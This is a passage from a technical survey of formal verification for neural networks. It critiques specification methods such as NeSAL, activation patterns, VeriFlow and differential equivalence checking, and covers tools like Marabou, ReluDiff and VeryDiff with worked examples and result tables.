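Mangal and colleagues used the attribute labels to derive 522 comparisons that should hold, 72 of them for trucks. They tested these on labelled pictures, and most held consistently, with exceptions such as those involving text on trucks. They then tried to prove only the comparisons that held on over 95 per cent of training pictures. The tests on labelled pictures give some evidence that CLIP's concepts match human ones. Xie and colleagues provide no such evidence for their detectors.

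An attempt to prove the properties for all embeddings failed because most embeddings correspond to no meaningful picture. Mangal and colleagues next drew a box around the embeddings of all pictures that the classifier assigned to a class, then a smaller box around those it classified correctly. Violations became smaller but did not disappear. Splitting the pictures into groups with similar neuron activity gave still smaller boxes, 11 for trucks and 10 for cars. No comparison failed in two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes, but each of these contained only one embedding. The researchers conclude that the properties hold "only in small regions", much like local robustness.

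Another weakness is that the concepts in the claim come from the classifier's own embedding, so they can inherit its mistakes. In one example, the classifier mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP recognised the plane when given the picture directly, but also classified it as a ship when the researchers passed the classifier's embedding through the linear map. A specification built this way is therefore not the independent check that Xie and colleagues consider crucial. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their verification is sound only relative to the concept map.

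### Activation patterns as definitions

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, look for neurons of f that behave the same way on nearly all training images of a class, so they need no second network. For a threshold δ of 0.99, the pattern for the digit 1 lists the neurons that are on for at least 99 per cent of training images of a 1, and those that are off for at least 99 per cent. An input follows the pattern if all the listed neurons are in the required state. Lowering δ adds neurons to the list, so fewer inputs follow the pattern.

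The researchers counted how many MNIST test images follow the pattern for 1:

| δ | Images of a 1 (out of 1,135) | Images of other digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

With δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that f classifies every input that follows the pattern as a 1, not just inputs near a given image. The network had layers of 256 neurons, far larger than those in the NeSAL experiments. Restricting inputs to the pattern removes many of the case splits the solver would otherwise need. The pattern covers 959 test images, or 84 per cent of the 1s, so the proof is not vacuous. Proofs of local robustness around the training images would have covered none of these test images, because different images of the same digit are much further apart than the changes that verifiers can usually handle.

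The 84 per cent figure is for the digit 1, which had the best coverage. Adding up the counts for all ten digits gives 78 per cent, and 24 test images follow the pattern of a digit other than their label. Geng and colleagues report the proof over the whole input space only for the digit 1. For all pairs of digits, they proved that no input can follow both patterns when δ is 0.99, but when δ is 1 they could construct inputs that follow two patterns.

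They also combined patterns with local robustness by considering only images that are near a given image and follow the pattern. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they took seven images with known counterexamples and checked robustness within a distance of 0.12, ten times the competition's. With δ = 0.9 they could prove three of the seven claims, each of which excluded only one particular wrong class. This guarantee is weaker than ordinary robustness because it ignores nearby images that break the pattern, as adversarial examples often do.

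Geng and colleagues call the pattern a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1, but it defines the digit in terms of f's own neurons. If a strange 7 switches on the same neurons as a 1, it follows the pattern, and the proof guarantees that f misclassifies it as a 1. The proof shows that f is consistent, and only the counts on labelled images connect the pattern with actual 1s. Each newly trained network also needs a new pattern, while a stop-sign detector can be reused.

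Later work makes the patterns smaller. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) search for the fewest neurons that suffice for a proof, and report that this widens the regions they can verify by several orders of magnitude. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) deals with networks that manage computer systems, for instance by controlling network congestion. Its tool, SpecTRA, derives specifications from existing reference algorithms for the same task. Experts can read these specifications and apply them to other networks. This method can't be used for stop signs, because there is no trusted algorithm for recognising them.

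### NeSAL since 2022

There is little sign that anyone has used NeSAL in a new experiment. Neider, one of its inventors, returned to the idea with Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines such as self-driving cars and drones. They mention neuro-symbolic verification as one way to state properties that connect a neural network with the symbolic software that uses its output, but they add no experiments with it. They also want large pretrained models to act as assistants whose work something else checks, rather than as "trusted oracles". The role of g in a NeSAL claim is close to that of a trusted oracle.

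When a full proof is infeasible, Zheng and colleagues recommend a monitor that checks the machine during operation and switches control to a simpler, verified controller when a safety condition is about to fail. In the stop-sign example, the car could run g alongside f and brake whenever g detects a sign, whatever f outputs. The car as a whole would then satisfy the stop-sign claim without any proof about f. It would still drive past a sign that both networks missed, and it would brake for any balloon that g misclassified as a sign.

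## Solver experiments: is the classifier confident on typical and on unusual inputs?

A classifier can output the right class while barely preferring it to another. The confidence property of Xie and colleagues therefore asks how strongly f prefers its answer, and only on images that resemble the data. In words, f should classify every input from the data distribution "correctly with high confidence". In NeSAL, with an autoencoder g as the specification network, they write

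{ true } y₁ ← f(x) ∧ y₂ ← g(x) { (d(x, y₂) ≤ ε ∧ argmax(y₁) = c) → conf > δ }.

If g reproduces x to within ε and f answers c, then f's confidence in c must exceed δ.

### The confidence score

For n logits, the score is

conf = (n · y_c − sum of the other logits) / n.

Suppose the highest of ten logits is 12 and the other nine add up to 20. The score is (10 × 12 − 20)/10 = 10. This score is linear in the logits, so a solver for linear arithmetic can use it without approximating an exponential.

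However, the score can change when the softmax probabilities do not. Adding 10 to every logit in the example raises the top one to 22 and the sum of the others to 110, so the score becomes (220 − 110)/10 = 11. The probabilities stay the same because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding k to all n logits raises the score by k/n. On any bounded set of inputs, an engineer could therefore meet any threshold by adding a large constant to the output biases, without changing any prediction or probability. The same δ may be strict for one trained network and lenient for another. Dividing the sum of the other logits by n − 1 instead of n would fix this, because the score would then be the gap between the top logit and the average of the rest.

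Even the corrected score would say little about the runner-up, which is usually what makes an answer doubtful:

| Ten logits | Score | Softmax probability of the top class |
|---|---|---|
| 12, and nine of about 2.2 | 10 | 99.95% |
| 12, 11.9, and eight of about 1.0 | 10 | 52% |
| the first row with 10 added to each logit | 11 | 99.95% |

A network that can hardly decide between two digits gets the same score as one that has practically no doubt.

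### Neither correctness nor distribution shift

The formula never compares f's answer with a true label, although the description in words includes "correctly". For c = 2 and δ = 10, f satisfies the claim if it labels a 7 as a 2 with a score of 15, but violates it if it correctly labels a 2 with a score of 8. Low confidence may be appropriate for some images, such as a handwritten digit that could be either a 4 or a 9. To include correctness, an engineer could add a detector for class c and require f to answer c whenever both the detector and the autoencoder accept the image.

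Delvecchio and colleagues describe the property as the "stability of high-confidence predictions" and credit NeSAL with evaluating "model confidence under distributional shifts". Neither description fits the formula. Stability would require comparing f's outputs on two inputs, but the formula evaluates f on only one. A distribution shift is a change in the data after training, for instance because it starts to snow. The formula allows any output from f on a snowy picture that g reconstructs badly, because its "if" part is then false, and it treats a snowy picture that g reconstructs well as typical.

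### Two hundred thresholds, no proof

Xie and colleagues varied ε from 0.05 to 0.14 in steps of 0.01 and δ from 1 to 20 in steps of 1. Their prototype refuted all 2,000 resulting claims. The researchers had not trained the networks to satisfy the property.

Most of these 2,000 refutations are redundant. A counterexample for ε = 0.05 and δ = 1 also refutes the other 199 claims about the same networks and class, because a larger ε admits more images and a larger δ demands more confidence. Lowering both thresholds until a proof succeeded would have been more informative, because it would have measured how low they must be for the claim to be provable.

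It is also unclear how much of the real data the claims cover. For the digits, the autoencoder compresses 196 pixels into ten numbers and then reconstructs the image, and under the L∞ distance a single pixel that is off by more than ε excludes the image. Xie and colleagues do not report how many test images pass this filter. The counterexamples show that some inputs pass, so the claims are not vacuous, but it is possible that few real digits do.

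To find out whether the autoencoder improves the counterexamples, the researchers dropped it and checked the remaining claim on the digit networks with the original Marabou:

{ true } y₁ ← f(x) { argmax(y₁) = c → conf > δ }.

The counterexamples were often random noise, and the researchers could not find one that looked close to the dataset. They print two counterexamples to the claim with the autoencoder and call these images substantially more meaningful. The two images are the best evidence in the evaluation that a specification network can help with debugging, though the researchers selected them and judged them by eye. An engineer can look at a low-confidence digit and decide whether f needs more training or the digit is ambiguous.

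### VeriFlow: typical inputs as the image of a ball

The autoencoder's threshold ε has no probabilistic meaning, so a claim with ε = 0.05 could cover half of all digits or one in a thousand. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) replaces the autoencoder with a flow model, an invertible network that turns simple random numbers into data. A user can then ask for the most typical q per cent of inputs, meaning the region where the model's probability density is highest, with a total probability of q per cent.

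A flow consists of layers that are easy to undo. An additive coupling layer splits its input into two parts, leaves one part unchanged, and adds to the other a number computed from the first. With two inputs, a layer might be

(a, b) → (a, b + ReLU(a)).

The layer that maps (a, b) to (a, b + ReLU(a)) sends (2, 1) to (2, 3). To undo this, we read off a = 2 and subtract ReLU(2) = 2 from the second number. Any ReLU network can compute the added number, because undoing the layer never requires inverting that network. Like a ReLU network, the whole flow can be encoded in the solver's linear arithmetic.

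The example layer shifts each vertical line up or down as a whole, so it doesn't change areas. Other layers in VeriFlow may stretch space, but only by the same factor everywhere. The flow therefore divides the density of every point by the same constant when it maps the point to an image, so the points with the highest density before the flow still have the highest density after it.

Abu Zaid and colleagues choose random numbers whose densest region has a simple shape. The density depends only on the sum of the absolute values, |z₁| + … + |z_d|, and falls as this sum grows. The most typical q per cent of these random points are therefore those for which the sum is at most r, where r is the q-th percentile of the sum. They form a ball of radius r with flat sides, so linear inequalities describe it. The most typical q per cent of images are exactly the outputs of the flow on this ball.

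This restriction applies to the input z, so the verifier can use it from the first layer, whereas an autoencoder's result is available only at the output.

### Confident on typical digits, unsure in the tail

Abu Zaid and colleagues shrank the MNIST digits to 10 by 10 pixels and trained a separate flow for each digit, with three coupling layers of 100 neurons. The classifiers were about 90 per cent accurate. Training one flow per digit makes sense, because a typical region containing both 3s and 8s would also contain the images between them. If confidence were measured by softmax probability, the two classes would tie somewhere in between, with at most 50 per cent each, and every classifier would fail the confidence check. A classifier can be confident on all the typical 7s, however, if the region contains only that digit.

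For a digit τ with flow g, the claim about typical inputs is that, for every z in the ball for 1 per cent, f's confidence exceeds δ whenever it classifies g(z) as τ. The researchers used NeSAL's score, which depends on constants, and set δ to 17 for the digits 7 and 8. The classifier violated the claim for both digits. The solver returned noise when it ran without the flow, and images that resemble a 7 and an 8 when it ran with it.

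By definition, the region contains only one per cent of the images that the flow generates, so even a proof would have left almost all digits unchecked.

A classifier should be unsure where it has no training examples, so Abu Zaid and colleagues also checked the claim that its confidence stays low on atypical images. Their region contains the 9 per cent of images between the 90th and the 99th percentile and leaves out the last 1 per cent, which extends to infinity. They later write that the claim covers the most typical 1 per cent, which is probably an error because the claim is about atypical images. With δ = 8 and the digits 0 and 9, the solver again found violations, in this case odd-looking digits that the classifier labelled with high confidence.

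The researchers go too far in treating these counterexamples as signs of poor calibration, meaning that confidence does not match the chance of being right. If the flow fits the data, 9 per cent of real zeros lie in this region, so it does have training examples. The researchers also say that the classifications were reasonable. High confidence is justified when a zero is unusually wide but still obviously a zero. The claim would be more convincing for the last 1 per cent, though that region would need some other limit to keep it bounded.

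### What ran fast, and what "1 per cent" means

To measure running times, the researchers needed a true claim, since a solver can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample. They chose a class-recognition claim that the classifier always outputs 0 on part of the ball representing the most typical 1 per cent of zeros. The claim covers only part of the ball because they compared Marabou with ERAN, a verifier based on abstract interpretation, whose zonotopes cannot represent the whole ball exactly.

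For classifiers with one to 15 layers, Marabou and ERAN both finished within seconds, and their running times grew linearly with depth, though Marabou was up to 70 times slower. When the researchers kept the one-layer classifier and enlarged the input region, Marabou reached the 200-second limit at a size for which ERAN completed its proof within 20 milliseconds. Abu Zaid and colleagues suspect that Marabou is fast only while its preliminary bounds determine whether most of the ReLUs are active or inactive. ERAN cannot return counterexamples, so it cannot replace Marabou when an engineer wants to see a failure. None of these runs proved a claim about the classifier's confidence.

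The most serious problem is that inputs from the "most typical" region can look nothing like a digit. This can happen with the Laplace distribution, one of those the researchers tried. With 100 coordinates, each with an average absolute value of 1, the sum of the absolute values is usually close to 100, and the ball for the most typical 1 per cent has a radius of about 78. One corner of this ball has 78 in a single coordinate and 0 in all others. It counts as typical because its density is higher than an ordinary point's, but a random point will almost never have such a large coordinate. The flow has learned nothing about inputs like this. Solvers tend to return extreme points, so they often find such corners.

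The researchers reduced the problem by using a different distribution, in which the sum follows the same log-normal curve whatever the number of coordinates. The curve's median is about 2.7, and the radius for 1 per cent is about 0.85. On full-size MNIST, the new distribution also fitted the data better than the Laplace or normal distribution did. But with both the Laplace and log-normal versions, the predicted sums matched those of real digits poorly at the low end, which determines the most typical 1 per cent. The percentage in a VeriFlow claim is therefore the model's own estimate, which an engineer can test by running the flow backwards on held-out images and counting how many land in the ball.

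### Certification under learned shifts

Neither the autoencoder nor VeriFlow shows how a classifier copes with snow or fog. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, address this with an image generator G, the kind of second network already mentioned in connection with Marabou 2.0. They train it on pairs of normal and altered images, and it turns one image x̄ and a short list of numbers z into an altered version of x̄. For an image with the known label c, the claim is

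‖z‖ ≤ δ → f classifies G's output for x̄ and z as c, for all z.

Here δ limits the size of the shift and is not a confidence threshold. The claim is local and, unlike the NeSAL confidence property, concerns correctness because it contains a true label. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents the same approach and contrasts such proofs with randomized smoothing, an earlier method for distribution shifts whose guarantees hold only with a certain probability.

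Image generators usually end in sigmoids, one for each output value, so 784 for an MNIST image and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 colour image. Wu and colleagues first enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines and use Marabou to search for a counterexample. Any counterexample it finds may be spurious. For example, Marabou might assign a sigmoid the input 0 and the output 0.7, when the true output is 0.5. The method then adds an upper bound made of two line segments that meet at (0, 0.5), which excludes the false value but no part of the sigmoid curve. Marabou searches again, and the process repeats until it proves the claim, finds a real counterexample or runs out of time.

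The refinement brought a modest gain at some cost. For one pair of MNIST networks, the largest shift that the method could certify rose from 0.139 to 0.157 on average, while the average time rose from 8 to 84 seconds. Wu and colleagues then tried ordinary classifiers on the first 100 test images that each classified correctly. The table shows how many of the 100 they could certify for a selection of shifts:

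| Images and shift | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The rows are not directly comparable because another learned network scales z for each image, so the same δ can allow a large change in one image and a small change in another. To see how much fog δ = 0.2 allows, an engineer has to generate images and look at them.

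In a further experiment on MNIST, Wu and colleagues certified 62 per cent of images at δ = 0.1 for a classifier with ordinary training, and 87 per cent for one whose training data had been extended with a model of the shift. The two classifiers had almost the same accuracy on normal test images.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the quality of the generator. They rely on an earlier theorem that, if training goes well, the generator can probably produce an image within a small distance β of any real altered image. But a proof about the generated image does not cover the real one near it. To cover the real images too, the claim would have to include everything within β of each generated image, which would again let every pixel vary.

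### Global robustness above a confidence threshold

What Delvecchio and colleagues call the stability of high-confidence predictions is close to a property that Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, formalised and checked:

x and x′ are close ∧ conf(f(x)) > κ → f(x) = f(x′), for all pairs x, x′.

Here f(x) in the conclusion means the predicted class, and conf is the highest softmax probability. The property requires that a small change to the input never change a confident prediction, but it does not require the network to be confident. Confidence is usually low near the boundary between two classes, so the confidence threshold excludes the inputs that make unrestricted global robustness fail.

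Softmax contains exponentials, and the threshold is simple only for two outputs. Confidence above 0.75 then means that one logit exceeds the other by more than ln 3, or about 1.1. For n outputs, Athavale and colleagues compare the top logit only with the largest of the others, m:

S(y_c − m − ln(n − 1)) ≤ softmax probability of c ≤ S(y_c − m),

where S is the sigmoid, which they in turn replace with 35 straight pieces. The upper bound ignores all rivals except the strongest, and the lower bound treats all of them as equally strong. Leaving aside the small error from the straight pieces, the two bounds can differ by up to

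(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)².

This error is 0 for two outputs, 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. To prove robustness above κ, the solver must check the approximate network above κ minus this error, and the soundness theorem applies only where the approximate confidence exceeds 0.5. For ten digits, the error is too large even at κ = 1. The method therefore works only for classifiers with few outputs, and Athavale and colleagues give the range as two to five.

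The experiments used Marabou to check two copies of each network, with networks of up to 50 neurons and four datasets about people. On German Credit, which sorts loan applicants into good and bad risks, Marabou found counterexamples for confidence thresholds below 0.7. A binary search in steps of 0.05 gave 0.75 as the lowest threshold at which Marabou proved robustness, in 45 seconds. On the Adult (income) and Law School datasets, it proved robustness for every confidence above 0.5.

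These proofs are weaker than they sound. A classifier with two outputs always has a confidence of at least 0.5, so the threshold in the Adult and Law School claims excludes only exact ties. The proofs therefore imply that only categorical features, not continuous ones, can affect these networks' decisions, by the same small-step argument that rules out unrestricted global robustness for useful image classifiers. For German Credit, Athavale and colleagues report robustness at all input distances for confidence above 0.75. Either no applicant reaches that confidence, or those who do belong to groups in which no permitted change, however large, would alter the decision. The network's accuracy is 71 per cent, so if it is well calibrated, 0.75 is above its average confidence. The researchers warn that a network with low confidence can be vacuously safe. A solver query for a single input with confidence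 above 0.75 would settle whether this network is vacuously safe.

The fairness results are more informative. For COMPAS, a dataset on whether defendants reoffend, the researchers checked whether changing a defendant's ethnicity could change a confident prediction. Marabou found a counterexample in which the network's actual confidence was 0.969, and after almost three hours it proved that there are none above 0.999. It could not settle whether counterexamples exist between these values, because the network has three outputs and the softmax approximation is too coarse.

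Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, find the 2024 definition too strict. Suppose a network labels a picture "dog" with confidence 0.95 and a neighbouring picture "cat" with 0.51. This pair violates the 2024 definition but not their symmetric version, which counts a violation only if both confidences exceed the threshold. This weaker version suits a system in which a person reviews every uncertain answer, but it would not help if the system acted on the label "cat" regardless of its confidence.

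Athavale and colleagues' tool, TwoSAFE, follows both inputs through the network together and also bounds the difference between them. Suppose a ReLU's input can be anywhere between −1 and 1, but differs by at most 0.01 between the two runs. Bounding each run separately would allow one output to be 0 and the other 1. Since a ReLU never increases a difference, the joint analysis limits the gap to 0.01. They report that this extends verification from networks with 15 ReLUs to networks with a layer of 500, or with six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. Their benchmarks include a particle classifier used at CERN and a network that recognises human activities from wearable sensors. They checked the core of the soundness proof in Isabelle, a proof assistant.

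TwoSAFE can still leave a true claim undecided because zonotopes over-approximate. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* applies branch and bound to global robustness.

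## Solver experiments: do two networks compute the same function?

Global robustness compares two runs of one network. The third property that Xie and colleagues tested compares two networks on the same input:

{ true } y₁ ← f(x) ∧ y₂ ← g(x) { d(y₁, y₂) ≤ ε }.

The property to prove is that, on every input, each output of a network f lies within ε of the corresponding output of a reference network g. A proof would let an engineer carry results from g over to f. For example, if g never outputs more than 4.9 and f stays within 0.1 of g, then f never outputs more than 5. The main use is compression, where an engineer has already checked a large network g and wants to deploy a smaller or retrained copy f.

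### A hundred refutations

In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, f and g have equal sizes, although the paper describes the property as one about networks "of different architecture". They trained the two networks separately. Their prototype refuted all 100 claims, which had tolerances from 0.05 to 0.14.

This outcome was almost certain in advance. The pre-condition "true" allows arbitrarily large inputs, and a ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so each output changes at a constant rate far enough from the origin in any fixed direction. If an output of f grows by 3 per step and the same output of g by 2.9, the gap between them eventually exceeds any fixed tolerance, whether 0.14 or a million. The claim can therefore hold only if the two networks have exactly the same rates in every direction, which separately trained networks practically never do.

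Limiting pixels to values between 0 and 1 would remove this problem, but the claim would probably still fail. The networks were trained to match the labels of the training images, and nothing made f and g agree on the noise that fills most of the input space. Their logits can differ even on real digits, because the usual training objective depends only on the softmax probabilities. Running both networks on a few test images would probably have refuted most of the claims.

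### Four meanings of "the same"

The NeSAL property, ε-equivalence, suits networks whose outputs are quantities, such as a steering angle. For a classifier, the predicted class usually matters more, and top-1 equivalence compares only that. Top-k equivalence requires both networks to have the same k highest-scoring classes, in any order, which would suit a program that shows its user k suggestions. *Revisiting Differential Verification* introduced δ-top-1 equivalence, which requires both networks to predict the same class only where g's softmax probability for its predicted class is at least δ.

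These definitions can disagree about the same pair of outputs:

| Logits of g | Logits of f | Largest difference | Same top class | Same top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00, 1.95, 0 | 1.95, 2.00, 0 | 0.05 | no | yes |
| 2, 1, 0 | 12, 11, 10 | 10 | yes | yes |
| 2, 1, 0.9 | 2, 0.9, 1 | 0.1 | yes | no |

In the first row, f satisfies ε-equivalence with ε = 0.1 but gives a different answer from g. In the second row, the networks have identical softmax probabilities but violate ε-equivalence for every ε below 10. δ-top-1 equivalence does not constrain the first row, because g's confidence there is 48 per cent and δ must be at least 50 per cent.

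If f and g are ε-equivalent, they must choose the same class wherever g's top logit leads every other logit by more than 2ε. This is because the top logit can fall by at most ε between g and f, and any other logit can rise by at most ε. If g gives its top class a softmax probability of δ, the lead is at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). For ε = 1, f must therefore agree with g wherever δ is above about 0.88.

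In the worst case, checking whether two networks are equivalent is as hard as checking a single network, so practical methods exploit whatever the two networks have in common.

### Tracking the difference

The obvious way to compare f and g is to merge them into one network that outputs f(x) − g(x) and pass it to an ordinary verifier. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) shows why this gives loose bounds. Let g(x) = 2.1x and f(x) = 2x, with x between −1 and 1. If we bound each output separately, g lies in [−2.1, 2.1] and f in [−2, 2], so we can conclude only that the difference lies between −4.1 and 4.1. The true difference is −0.1x, which never exceeds 0.1 in size.

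A verifier can avoid this error by keeping x as a symbol, but only until it reaches a ReLU. ReLU(2.1x) and ReLU(2x) are not linear on this region, so ReluVal, an earlier tool, replaces them with the intervals [0, 2.1] and [0, 2]. The bounds on their difference are then −2.1 and 2.

Differential verification bounds the difference at every neuron alongside the values in each network, as Athavale and colleagues' TwoSAFE does for two runs of one network. Suppose a neuron outputs v in g and v + d in f, and the next layer multiplies this output by w in g and by w′ in f. The new difference is

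w′(v + d) − wv = w′d + (w′ − w)v.

The first term is the old difference scaled by the weight, and the second comes from the change in the weight. If v lies between 0 and 2, d is at most 0.01 in size, and the weights are 0.50 and 0.51, the new difference is at most 0.51 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.0251. Separate intervals for the two networks would allow a difference of about 1. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the bound can stay small through many layers.

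For two identical networks, both terms are 0 in every layer. Paulsen and colleagues' tool, ReluDiff, proved in less than a second that two such networks agree. ReluVal timed out on the merged network after several hours, and DeepPoly, a verifier with more precise bounds, could not prove that the networks agree.

If the final bound is too loose, ReluDiff halves the range of one input and repeats the analysis on each half. It chooses the input that most affects the difference between the networks, whereas ReluVal chooses the one that most affects the output. For one set of claims about ACAS Xu, ReluDiff needed 66,000 subregions and ReluVal more than 66 million.

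### Copies with rounded weights

Paulsen and colleagues rounded the weights of 49 networks from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers and compared each copy with its original, allowing 30 minutes per check:

| Networks | Hidden neurons | Inputs covered | ε | ReluDiff proved | ReluVal proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | regions of flight states | 0.05 | 123 of 142 | 69 |
| Digits | 300 | every pixel within 3 of 255 shades | 1 | 100 of 100 | 47 |
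| Digits | 1,024 | every pixel within 3 shades | 1 | 100 of 100 | 0 |
| Digits | 4,096 | every pixel within 3 shades | 1 | 22 of 100 | 0 |
| Digits, all three networks | 300–4,096 | three pixels, without limit | 1 | 300 of 300 | 297 |
| Human activities | 500 | all 561 inputs within 0.1 | 0.25 | 100 of 100 | 0 |

ReluDiff proved 745 of the 842 claims (88 per cent), and ReluVal proved 413 (49 per cent). For the digit network with 1,024 neurons, ReluDiff completed all 100 proofs about changes to every pixel in 78 seconds, while ReluVal reached its 30-minute limit on each one.

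These proofs guarantee less than ε-equivalence does. ReluDiff checks only the output for the target label, so another digit's logit could rise by more than 1 and overtake it. The calculation that gave 88 per cent confidence does not apply because it requires a bound on every output. Each claim about digits also covers only the neighbourhood of one test image.

### Retrained copies and different architectures

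Rounding a network to 16 bits changes its weights far less than retraining does. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* reports an average weight change of about 0.00009 for rounded ACAS Xu networks and 0.48 for retrained ones. ReluDiff was quick on the rounded networks but timed out on the retrained ones when the tolerance was small. The weight changes from retraining are large enough that the term (w′ − w)v dominates the bound.

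Separate training causes another difficulty, because neurons in the same position need not compute similar functions. Let g compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, and let f be the same network with its two hidden neurons swapped, so that f and g compute the same function. For x between −1 and 1, differential verification with plain intervals compares ReLU(x) with ReLU(−x) and allows an output difference of up to 4, while bounding each network separately allows only 2. An isomorphic-to declaration in Roy and colleagues' VNN-LIB 2.0 cannot guarantee that pairing neurons by position is useful. Networks with different numbers of layers have no natural pairing.

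Path enumeration needs no pairing. NNEquiv, the tool from the 2021 paper, sends a set of inputs through g and splits the set wherever a ReLU could be either on or off, so that g is linear on each piece. It then sends each piece through f and splits it further. Both networks are linear on every final piece, so linear programming can find their largest difference there. Because the number of pieces can grow exponentially, NNEquiv starts with approximate bounds and splits only where they are too loose. This and other improvements cut the total time for nine pairs of networks from 15 hours to 26 minutes.

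The researchers trained these pairs to imitate each other, unlike the pairs in the NeSAL experiment. NNEquiv proved all nine equivalent on limited input regions, taking between 85 and 327 seconds for each of the four ACAS Xu pairs at ε = 0.05. MILPEquiv, an older tool that turns both networks into one optimisation problem, timed out after three hours on three of the ACAS Xu pairs. But it was faster than NNEquiv on four of the five pairs of digit classifiers, which had 64 inputs, compared with five for the ACAS Xu networks. The only digit pair checked for ε-equivalence had a tolerance of 15, more than 100 times the largest that Xie and colleagues tried.

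NNEquiv was also better at finding disagreements. The researchers picked 900 regions around inputs where the networks were known to disagree and allowed two minutes for each. NNEquiv found a counterexample in 890, and MILPEquiv in at most 315.

Path enumeration works poorly when one network is a copy of the other with rounded weights, even though the two are almost the same. Matching ReLUs switch on at nearly identical inputs, so splitting at both switching points leaves extremely thin pieces between them. In one case, the linear programming solver returned very different maxima for the same problem. NNEquiv therefore uses exact fractions to check that a piece is empty before discarding it.

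### Agreement where the original is confident

VeryDiff, the tool from *Revisiting Differential Verification*, tracks the difference between two networks with zonotopes instead of intervals, using one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference. For ε-equivalence, VeryDiff's median speed-up was above 10 in eight of nine comparisons and 4.5 in the other. On pruned networks that classify particle jets at CERN, the median speed-up over the 2024 version of α,β-CROWN was more than 300.

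Tracking the difference did not help with top-1 equivalence. Suppose the analysis shows that class A's lead over class B changes by at most 0.1 between g and f. Top-1 equivalence must also hold for inputs where A leads by only 0.05 in g, and there the bound allows B to lead by 0.05 in f. A tighter bound leaves the same problem for inputs closer to the boundary between the classes. On a large region, top-1 equivalence is usually false anyway, because pruning shifts that boundary at least slightly.

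δ-top-1 equivalence leaves out the inputs near the boundary. With δ = 0.9, g's lead over every rival is at least ln 9, or about 2.2. If the lead changes by at most 0.1, f still prefers the same class by 2.1.

VeryDiff replaces the softmax condition with these linear conditions on the leads. With ten classes, confidence can be as low as 50 per cent even when the top class leads each of the other nine by 2.2. VeryDiff therefore has to prove agreement on more inputs than the claim covers, which keeps its proofs sound but makes some true claims harder to prove. The gap narrows as δ rises, and for δ = 0.99 the lowest possible confidence is 92 per cent. VeryDiff certified 327 per cent more δ-top-1 equivalence queries than α,β-CROWN.

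The equivalence claim is vacuously true if g's confidence never reaches δ in the chosen region. It also requires f to repeat any confident mistakes that g makes there, so an engineer who retrains a network to correct such mistakes can expect the claim to fail where the correction worked.

### Pruned and quantised networks since 2025

Differential verification relies on pairing neurons across the two networks. Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits, keeps every neuron, but pruning can break this pairing by removing whole neurons. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, restore it by replacing each removed neuron with a dummy that always outputs 0. They write that existing differential tools do not support pruned networks, but *Revisiting Differential Verification* had already mentioned padding with zeros and tested pruned classifiers in 2024.

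ε-equivalence fails whether a copy deviates by more than ε on 0.5 per cent of inputs or on 10 per cent, so Li and colleagues also relax the claim. Their method, SimCert, certifies that the two networks' outputs stay within ε of each other on at least a chosen share of the inputs in a region. They report larger certified regions than existing methods achieve on ACAS Xu, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The bounds can still be very loose. In an example with one input, SimCert's formula certifies that the outputs agree within ε on at least 24 per cent of the region, compared with 14 per cent for an older formula. Solving the example's linear bounds directly gives 78 per cent, which is easy with one input but much harder with hundreds.

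An engineer who only needs a compressed copy to keep one verified property does not have to prove that the two networks are equivalent. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses the original network's proof, which contains small sets of conditions that cannot all hold together. If a set is still contradictory in the compressed copy, the solver can skip the corresponding part of the search. Quantised copies preserved a relatively high share of these contradictions. Pruned copies differed more from their originals internally, so the search required more computation. *MUC-G4* acknowledges that its overall performance "may not be satisfactory" and attributes this largely to its use of a conventional linear programming solver.

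## Quantitative methods: how often and how badly a property is violated

NeSAL does not measure violations, as Delvecchio and colleagues noted. In the obstacle example with g = ReLU(4x − 1), the claim fails for x above 0.375 and up to 0.5, which is 12.5 per cent of readings if all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The solver returns only one of these readings. The claim requires braking when g detects an obstacle, which happens in 62.5 per cent of readings, so f makes the wrong choice in 20 per cent of those cases. When f is wrong, the score for driving on exceeds the score for braking by 1.5 − 3x, which falls from almost 0.375 at the lower end of the range to 0 at x = 0.5.

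### Existence, frequency and size

A solver determines whether any violation exists. An engineer may also want to know how often violations occur and how large they are. Measuring frequency requires a probability distribution over the inputs. We can measure size by the shortfall, the amount by which an output misses the requirement. Suppose one network fails by 0.001 on half of its inputs, and another fails by 5 on one input in a million. The solver reports a violation for both, but the second network fails less often and the first fails by a smaller amount.

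The frequency can change completely with the distribution, even though f, g and the claim stay the same:

| Sensor readings | Readings that violate the claim | Share of g's detections that violate it |
|---|---|---|
| evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 12.5% | 20% |
| 99% below 0.1, the rest evenly spread from 0.1 to 1 | 0.14% | 20% |
| evenly spread from 0.4 to 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
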